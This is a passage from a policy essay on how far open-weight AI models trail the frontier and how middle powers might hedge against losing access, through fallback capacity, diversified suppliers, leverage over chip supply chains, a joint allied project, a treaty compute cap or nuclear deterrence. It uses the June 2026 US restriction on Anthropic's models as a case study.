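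| Z.ai, on coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (April and May 2026) | Three weeks to two months |
| yaroslavvb, on a general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, on hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI, on all its tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |

### Autumn 2026 and the trend

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figures, based on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. On that date K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on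 1 December at a level that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on the day of Raschka's measurement. Raschka found a three-month lag instead, which is a good reason to distrust trend lines like Dborin's.

More specialised tests gave longer lags that autumn. The six-to-seven-month lag in hacking mentioned earlier was for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

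Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the record into three periods, each beginning when a leading company launched a new kind of model. Open models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023 to July 2024), eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the AI agent period. The catch-up time has roughly halved twice. But this measures the time taken to match the first model of each period, and the leaders had improved on that model by then.

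The estimate from 17 benchmarks puts the shortest lag in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and shows it growing since. Yaroslavvb's index puts the longest lag, 9.8 months, in December 2024, and shows it shrinking since then to between 2 and 3.5 months. Yaroslavvb warns that the index relies on today's hard benchmarks, which rank older models badly. Lambert (2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*) thought in February that the lag was holding steady at about six months, which seems the safest reading of these conflicting results.

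Even a steady lag leaves a noticeable gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models were 4.4 months behind on the length of task they could complete, which meant the leading models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long.

### What a lag in months leaves out

All these measurements start from public releases, and developers often have better models that they haven't released. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. If Ergo is level with Fable 5, counting from February would put it about nine months behind instead of under six. But such delays are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days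 after training GPT-4 to release it, so longer delays are unlikely to explain why the public lag has stayed short.

Retrospective estimates also count only the gaps that followers have already closed. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but forecast that Moonshot would not match Mythos Preview until 23 December, eight and a half months after that model's limited release. On Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 by early November, about seven weeks before the forecast date. This is only a rough check because Raschka and scaling01 used different indexes.

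A follower with an equally good model may still be able to run far fewer copies of it, a gap that benchmark scores don't measure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so storing it in memory at one byte per parameter takes about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. One set of chips can serve many people at once, but a government that wanted thousands of agents working on software or cyber defence would need many sets.

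Benchmarks also measure reliability badly. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better software as well as the gap between benchmarks and real jobs. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time, compared with about 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

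A country that wants to download a model also depends on someone choosing to publish it. Alibaba has published many of the most popular open-weight models, but Bloomberg reported that it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Governments can also block publication. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If Moonshot and Z.ai followed Alibaba, China's lag might not change, but other followers' lag would increase sharply.

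### How followers catch up, and what the leaders could stop

Most followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Followers use methods that others have published or that they can work out themselves. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in a public paper in 2017. Even without a paper, rivals can learn from a product that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though Epoch AI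 calls its estimate of OpenAI's compute speculative.

Leaders can slow this kind of copying by publishing less, as most already do, but they can't hide an ability they sell. They also can't control what followers tell one another. Lambert points out that Chinese developers openly build on each other's work, while in Silicon Valley technical secrets spread through private conversations. Leaders can use published methods too, so they would also lose something if everyone stopped publishing.

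Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, which is loosely called distillation. Weak evidence from Epoch AI suggests this can cut the compute needed for a given ability severalfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

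Distillation has limits. A version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a maths contest, close to R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. The newest models also learn a great deal by trial and error, which a follower has to do at its own expense. Lambert argues in the newsletter Interconnects that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3.

Leaders could shut this channel more easily than the others. They can block suspicious accounts or sell their strongest models only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, though they lose sales. They may also have training data that followers can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in areas where they can train directly on feedback from their users.

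Followers can also hire people who know how the leaders work, and some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Such hiring depends more on people's freedom to change jobs and countries than on what leaders publish, so governments could restrict it through visas and secrecy rules. At present, higher pay mostly draws researchers to the leaders. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there.

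Matching an old model gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Leaders can't prevent this, because much of the saving comes from better chips and widely known algorithms. But governments can limit who buys the chips, as the United States has done with China since 2022.

Epoch AI doubts that all this makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Its best guess is that the lag has been steady because the ratio of leaders' computing power to followers' has been steady. If so, the enormous data centres that American companies are building could lengthen the lag, even if copying stays as easy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

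### Who has caught up

The leading open-weight models used to be American and French. Meta and Mistral produced all the 2023 models in the list of key open-weight models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). Every model listed from January 2025 to July 2026 is Chinese, except one from OpenAI. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace China's turn to open weights in *Beyond DeepSeek* to late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came within weeks of each other.

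China's lag has shortened considerably. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI estimated that China had trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as little as four. China also has several strong developers, and in November 2025 CAISI noted that more of them were reaching the open-weight frontier. When one company falls behind, another usually releases a better model within months.

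When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The coding result did not refute Amodei's estimate, which was about hacking. A joint British and American government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

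Developers elsewhere have done less well, as far as dated results allow a comparison. The first three rows below use Epoch AI's index, the Japanese and Indian rows use the developers' own comparisons, and the Korean row uses Artificial Analysis's index.

| Country and developer | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-40B, May 2023 | 104 points, against 126 for GPT-4, from two months earlier |
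| France, Mistral | Mistral Large 2, November 2024 version | Level with GPT-4o, from six months earlier |
| France, Mistral | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | Just below OpenAI's o1-preview, from eight months earlier |
| Japan, Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B, October 2024 | Competitive with GPT-4, from 19 months earlier, on tasks in Japanese |
| South Korea, LG | K-EXAONE, January 2026 | About 32 points, when the best closed models had about 50 |
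| India, Sarvam | Sarvam 105B, March 2026 | Comparable to DeepSeek's R1, from 14 months earlier |

Mistral came closest, at about eight months behind in May 2025, while DeepSeek's updated R1, released three weeks later, was about five months behind. LG's model ranked seventh among open-weight models in January 2026. Some of the other efforts are less independent than they look. K2 Think, which the United Arab Emirates launched in September 2025, was an Alibaba model with further training. In January 2026 South Korea's government dropped Naver from its national model competition, partly because Naver had used a component from Alibaba.

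Training compute explains some of the difference. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 90 times as much as Falcon-40B. But Mistral Large 2 took about six times as much as DeepSeek's V3, which came out a month after the version of Mistral Large 2 in the table and scored nearly four points higher. DeepSeek evidently used its compute more efficiently, perhaps because it had spent more on experiments or had better researchers. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and the talent but has never seriously tried to compete.

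Several of these developers also had other aims. Sarvam builds for Indian languages, and Switzerland's public consortium released its national model's weights, data and training code, whereas the Chinese companies don't release their data or training code. So these developers' results show that keeping up is uncommon, but don't prove that a determined middle-sized country would fail.

### South Korea's memory chips and the Soviet Union's computers

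Followers have also had to chase moving frontiers in older technologies, with very different results. In February 1983 Samsung committed to making memory chips. It licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron, a small American company, and got help with manufacturing from Japan's Sharp. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers. By the end of the year it had a working chip, about four years after the Japanese and American leaders.

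Samsung's lag then shrank with each generation, from about two years for the 256-kilobit chip to one year for the 1-megabit chip and six months for the 4-megabit chip. In 1992 Samsung developed a 64-megabit chip ahead of its rivals and became the largest maker of this type of memory.

Soon after Samsung entered the market, the price of a 64-kilobit chip fell by roughly 90%. The company lost money for years, and its other businesses and cheap government-directed credit paid for the next factories. It also had some luck in 1986, when the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that raised the price of Japanese chips just as Samsung needed customers.

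The Soviet Union began from a stronger position in computing. Its BESM-6, designed by Sergei Lebedev in the mid-1960s, could perform about a million operations a second, which was good by European standards. But Soviet industry made many incompatible machines with little software. At the end of 1967 the government decided to build a single family of computers, and planners chose to make it compatible with IBM's System/360 so that it could run IBM's programs. Lebedev and others objected that copying would leave the country permanently behind.

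IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965. The first Soviet copies reached customers around 1972, two years after IBM announced the next family, the System/370. Copies of that appeared in the late 1970s, again about seven years late, when IBM was already moving on again. Western estimates from the 1980s generally put Soviet mainframes about a decade behind, and the lag in personal computers was longer. Copying did give Soviet users far more software than they would otherwise have had, and nobody knows whether Lebedev's alternative would have done better.

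Access to suppliers was one large difference. Samsung bought its machines from the companies that equipped the leaders, while Western export controls forced the Soviet Union to make most of its own components, many of which were unreliable. Samsung also learned how to make chips and soon started work on each generation before it had finished the last, while Soviet engineers spent years reconstructing a finished product without having seen its successor. Samsung had to compete with Japanese companies abroad, whereas Soviet factories had production targets and customers who could not buy elsewhere.

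Chinese AI developers resemble Samsung in most of these respects. They compete hard with one another, sell abroad and increasingly develop their own methods. Like the Soviet computer industry, they have trouble buying the best equipment, so chip controls are probably a more serious threat to them than secrecy. Neither case shows what would happen if the leaders' products did much of the research for the next generation, because memory chips and mainframes never did that to the extent that AI may.

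France, Japan and South Korea are in nearly the opposite position. They can buy advanced chips, hire from the leaders and sell to the same customers, as Samsung could in 1983. But so far, no owner or government has been willing to fund successive generations of their developers' models on anything like the leaders' scale.

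## Ways a state behind in AI could keep a way back

Premise 4 of the argument is that no affordable hedge exists in AI. Whether that is true depends on what a state wants the hedge for. It may want parity, meaning a model as good as the leaders' own. It may settle for a fallback, a weaker model that keeps ministries and hospitals running if a supplier cuts them off. Or it may want enough bargaining power that no supplier would risk cutting it off. Existing proposals range in cost from tens of millions to hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because their aims differ.

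### AI latency

AI latency is a way to get a fallback. Ward-Jackson and McBride borrow the idea of surge capacity from the arms industry, in which a country keeps factories that could expand quickly in a war. They think Europe can't afford to go much further than that, and cite an estimate that a fully European set of chips, cloud services and models would cost $300 billion and take ten years.

They would start with a few willing countries, because agreement across Europe would take too long. Each country would need a national body that already knows how to build or adapt open models, such as Mistral in France. The group would then do five things:

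1. Run a permanent programme that distils leading open-weight models and trains them further for local needs.
2. Pay for shared data and computing power on its own soil.
3. Train and keep people who can do every step of the work, from preparing data to running the finished model.
4. Buy some open-source AI for government use, and practise switching between suppliers.
5. Agree in advance what counts as a crisis, so that everyone expands the programme at the same time.

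Their example of the permanent programme is Singapore's SEA-LION, which adapts open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba to the languages of South-East Asia. In 2023 Singapore announced S$70 million (about $52 million) for a national programme that built on SEA-LION.

Other countries are spending much more. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, puts South Korea's planned investment in sovereign AI at $75 billion and says India's national programme has installed more than 38,000 chips. All three countries depend on foreign hardware, which Gupta considers the central weakness of such programmes. But a foreign government that blocks new chip deliveries can't easily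 switch off chips already installed, so a country that owns its chips is still safer than one that only rents access to a model.

Japan's cluster gives a rough idea of what latency might cost. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a government project would pay about $95,000 to buy and install each previous-generation chip. At that price, the cluster's 27,500 chips would cost $2.6 billion, and replacing them every five years would cost about $500 million a year. A large economy can afford that, but Japan would have to keep paying it, whereas plutonium it separated in the 1990s is still usable.

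Agreeing on what counts as a crisis may be harder than finding the money. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Their possible triggers include sudden export restrictions and the loss of access to models in critical sectors. An armed attack is usually obvious, but a supplier can make a model worse without telling anyone. Gupta calls this a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows the model's responses, lets its accuracy slip or replaces it with an older version. A government might need months of testing to prove this, and the supplier could deny it.

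A sudden cut is easier to recognise, but it may be over before the group agrees on a response. The American cut in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. The group could avoid part of the problem by running its fallback model all the time. Each government could then switch to it on its own authority, and only the decision to build something bigger would need a joint vote.

Leicht mainly objects that a developer a few months behind the frontier is of little use whatever Washington does. If Washington withholds the best models and those models determine economic and military strength, a second-best model doesn't help. The follower would also find it harder to keep up, because it can't distil a model it can't use. If Washington keeps selling the best models, a country would do better to buy them.

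This objection leaves out the case in which access comes and goes, which is closer to what has happened so far. A fallback would also be good enough for letters, translation and other work that doesn't depend on what rivals have, though the objection is much stronger for armies and cyber defence. Leicht's earlier essay *Import Imperatives* recommended a similar fallback, a weaker developer that close allies share in case someone cuts them off.

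Washington might also oppose a fallback that anyone could download. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht imagines the US objecting that publishing near-frontier models would give dangerous abilities to every terrorist and hostile government, and would leave American companies about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. The allies could meet most of this objection by sharing the model only among themselves.

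### Buying from several suppliers

A state can also accept that it will never build a frontier model and try to make its imports more secure. *Import Imperatives* warns that a supplier may raise its prices or sell a worse version, as software companies sometimes do, or may serve its home market first when it is short of computing power. A country can protect itself against the first two dangers by building systems that work with any company's model. To prepare for a shortage, it can buy from data centres in several places or build enough of its own to run imported models, since it can't stockpile access to someone else's computers as it stockpiles oil.

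The most serious danger is that a foreign government bans all exports. Leicht suggests preparing for this with a few secure data centres for national security work, as well as the shared fallback developer. Leicht doesn't think a country can remove the danger completely, because relying on its own weaker models in peacetime would make its economy poorer.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have technical skill and face no immediate threat to their existence, use a mix of suppliers. They would require suppliers' products to work together, set money aside and negotiate replacement contracts in advance. Chatham House warns that this is complicated and costs more than relying on one supplier. Buying from American, Chinese and European companies may also make all three governments suspicious.

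The United States may discourage this kind of hedging. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar members from also joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Brookings notes that the draft does not name China, so it could also cover a project that European and Asian allies started among themselves. Nobody outside the department knows whether it sent the letter.

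### What the June 2026 cut showed

The best test of imports so far began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. It put Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale, and limited Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations to help them find and fix software flaws.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either version, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

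The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already download.

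| Who | What happened |
|---|---|
| The public in every country, including the United States | Lost Fable 5 on 12 June and got it back on 1 July |
| A set of American organisations | Lost Mythos 5 and got it back after government approval on 26 June |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Lost access to Mythos in June and had Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco | Kept an earlier preview of Mythos throughout |

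The rows on ENISA and the early testers come from Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

Ordinary users lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and the model they had used the week before still worked. Cutting off access to a model that a country's banks and hospitals had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

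Mythos is a better guide to how allies might fare. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The first organisations to regain access were all American. The Next Web (2026) reported that Brussels had to negotiate with the White House, not Anthropic, to get access back. A contract with the company would therefore have been little help.

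A second American supplier would not have been much better. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Buying from several American companies protects a country from a decision by one of them, but not from a decision by Washington. Washington could not have restricted a Chinese open-weight model, but such models lagged in hacking ability by more than the three months that ENISA waited for Mythos 5. For cyber defence, the EU therefore got a better tool by waiting for American permission than it could have got from open models.

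Leicht calls a complete cut-off a nuclear option because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. The controls ended quickly. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter against them within a week. Fortune (2026) described politicians around the world as panicking about their dependence and reported renewed European calls for home-grown AI.

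But the harm a cut does to the country imposing it can only deter a government that considers it. In Leicht's account, the administration was reacting to a domestic security worry and hardly considered allies when it chose export controls. So importers can probably expect cuts to be short, because they harm the United States, but it may still impose them without weighing that harm.

### Controlling something the leaders need

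Some states supply things that AI developers can't do without. The clearest example is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. A country in this position doesn't need its own model to bargain with the leading states.

Ward-Jackson concedes in *The Future's Not Set*, however, that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure. The United States could retaliate in defence, finance and trade, where the Netherlands has far more to lose.

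Ward-Jackson thinks allies should therefore combine what they have. Judith Dada's list in *The Economist*, drawn up after the June cut, includes Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent. A group with all of these could withstand more retaliation than any one member. Nobody has seriously tried this, so there is no evidence yet that it would work.

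Threats to withhold equipment would also take effect slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries, the machines already in chip factories would keep running, and chipmakers would first notice missing spare parts and delayed expansion. Washington, by contrast, shut off two AI models in an evening. The leaders could probably go without deliveries for longer than an economy that depended on their models could go without them.

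Such leverage lasts longer when the product is harder to replace. ASML and its partners took about two decades to develop extreme ultraviolet machines, which suggests that a rival would need many years. But American control of some of the technology in the machines already limits this leverage. ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American export rules apply to some foreign equipment that uses American technology.

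Alongside Leicht's advice to acquire these bottlenecks, Reed's (2026) summary of the 80,000 Hours interview adds that the United States has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut out the countries that hold them. AI that speeds up engineering would make that easier. Using the leverage would increase the incentive, so it is safest as a threat that nobody has to carry out.

A country can also lose leverage without realising it by letting a foreign company buy a domestic one. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers this a major strategic loss, and recommends that governments gain the power to block such sales. It also points out that nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s as ASML is now.

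The leaders are more likely to accept a modest demand. Leicht would use these supplies only to protect the sale of chips to an allied AI project. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to the project, the allies would withhold machines, materials and perhaps memory chips that Nvidia needs. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue, and Washington would only have to let an American company do business. Brookings advises against using supplies as a threat, because that would start the confrontation the allies want to avoid. It would rather make the mutual dependence more visible, as a reason for restraint.

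### A joint frontier project

A group of allies could try for parity by building a frontier model together. Leicht's estimate of about $500 billion over four years is made up of roughly these parts:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit opposition at home, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
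| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht presents these figures as informed guesses at the right order of magnitude. Staff costs are so high because a government project can't offer shares that might make researchers rich. It would instead have to pay about 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each and compensate new staff for the shares they gave up by leaving American companies.

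The most likely founding members on short notice are the EU, Canada and Australia. $125 billion a year would be about half a percent of their combined output. Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, so governments can find money on this scale when they consider something urgent.

The EU doesn't yet consider AI very urgent. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, but Brookings calculates that the public commitment has shrunk since the EU announced the plan in early 2025.

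Waiting would also make the project more expensive. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. If that rate held, a group that waited five years would pay $1.5 trillion, three times today's price. The earlier estimates for a single frontier training run rise much faster, though one run is only a small part of Leicht's budget. On Leicht's numbers, delay makes the way back more expensive but doesn't close it.

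Besides money, the project would need American chips, and American coding agents until it had built its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch if things went well, but it would be much slower without good coding agents.

Washington could also offer individual members a better deal. Leicht questions whether Britain would refuse large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls. South Korea and Japan are also doubtful members because both rely on the United States for their defence. Leicht's remedy is to have members commit most of their money at the start, in a form they can't withdraw.

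Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. Ward-Jackson accepts most of the analysis but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing, and proposes that the allies first form the group to bargain for access to American models. If the bargaining worked, they would save $500 billion. If the United States broke up the group one member at a time, they would have learned, before paying for a joint project, that it would have failed in the same way. If the bargaining worked only for a time, they could use the alliance to build the model.

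One weakness in this plan is that both steps depend on the same supplies. If the allies threatened to withhold chipmaking machines and then backed down, they could hardly use that threat again to protect a joint project. A year of failed talks would also add about $200 billion to the price. But no group of governments is about to spend $500 billion on a model, so the allies would lose little by trying the cheaper step first.

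### Agreed limits on the leaders

An international agreement could slow frontier AI development, so that followers have less ground to make up. Finke considers an agreement between NATO countries and China to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. No such agreement exists. In July 2026 Chatham House judged that the Trump administration would not accept even a pause in development.

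Finke points out that a limit on computing power would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would still improve. Some rough arithmetic shows how much it might slow things down. On the earlier figures, a fivefold yearly growth in computation and a threefold gain from algorithms, effective computation grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Five years under the cap would bring as much progress as

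5 × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 2 years

at the ordinary pace. A state that trained nothing in that time would return about two years behind by today's standards, instead of five. If the cap stayed at the size of today's largest runs, a run at the limit would also get cheaper as chips improved. By the earlier estimates it would cost about $68 million in 2031, against at least $16 billion for a frontier run without a cap.

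So a cap could remove most of the financial barrier to returning, but a returning state would still have to learn five years of new methods, some of them secret. The leaders might even develop new methods faster than before, because a cap on single training runs would free many of their chips for experiments and for AI systems that do research. A follower would probably keep its place only if it kept training its own models during the agreement.

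How the agreement ends also matters. Finke reviewed eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, including the NPT, and found that none set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. The proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the limit. If the members can't agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

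A member could leave earlier by giving four months' notice and citing extraordinary events, much as Article X of the NPT allows. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members would need time to respond before it could use the chips, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

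Finke includes the withdrawal clause because of the threat from that outside country. Without that threat, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because of the disputes that followed North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

A four-month notice period suits members that are already ahead. An American company could use it to prepare, then start a much larger training run on chips it already owned. A follower with no large data centre would have to build one, and even the fastest gigawatt-scale site now planned will take 12 months. Both countries would have the same legal right to leave, but the follower could make little use of it. The same is true under the NPT of Japan and a country with no nuclear industry.

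A longer notice period for withdrawal would help followers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battleships and battle fleets, required two years' notice. That is about how long a large data centre usually takes to build. When Japan gave notice in 1934, the other navies had until the end of 1936 to prepare. But a two-year period would be dangerous for everyone if an outsider could catch up in four months, so members would have to decide which risk worried them more.

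Followers could also ask for limits on how many chips each member may hold, or for a gradual end to the cap. Finke expects the cap to rise in stages, which would give followers more time than a sudden end. The fixed term puts them at a disadvantage, because developers could spend the last year or two stockpiling chips for when the cap expires, and the richest could stockpile the most.

Finke assumes that no member of the agreement has the technical means to halt another's AI development, so the main penalty for cheating would be a loss of reputation. A follower that relied on a cap would therefore depend largely on the leaders' good faith, as it already does when it imports their models.

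### Nuclear weapons as protection

A state that falls behind in AI might not need to catch up if it could still deter its rivals from attacking. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whoever wins the AI race will not "rule the world" while other countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked.

Goldstein and Salib think nuclear arsenals may be hard for even very advanced AI to disable. A bomb is simple technology by today's standards, and a missile can work with 1950s equipment, so there may be little in either to hack. Submarines hide in a large ocean, and better sensors can't detect a sound that fades before it reaches them. Fearon's argument about decoys and mobile weapons supports this view. But the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to find the weapons with better sensors and disable them with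 billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure who is right, and mention the systems that transmit launch orders as a possible weak point.

A government that feared losing its arsenal, even mistakenly, might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which would need no missiles and so could not be intercepted. Each of these steps would make the state harder to disarm and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

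France and Britain have this protection, but most other countries behind in AI have no bomb. Japan, Germany and South Korea depend on American weapons, so the government that protects them in a nuclear crisis can also cut off their AI. A latent state could build its own weapons, and might see more reason to as it fell further behind, but its first few warheads would be vulnerable.

Nuclear weapons also deter only threats to a country's vital interests. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk nuclear war over it. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with far better AI to win more of the wars that don't threaten such interests. France could probably still deter an invasion in 2035, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over foreign AI taking its software companies' customers or hacking its hospitals.
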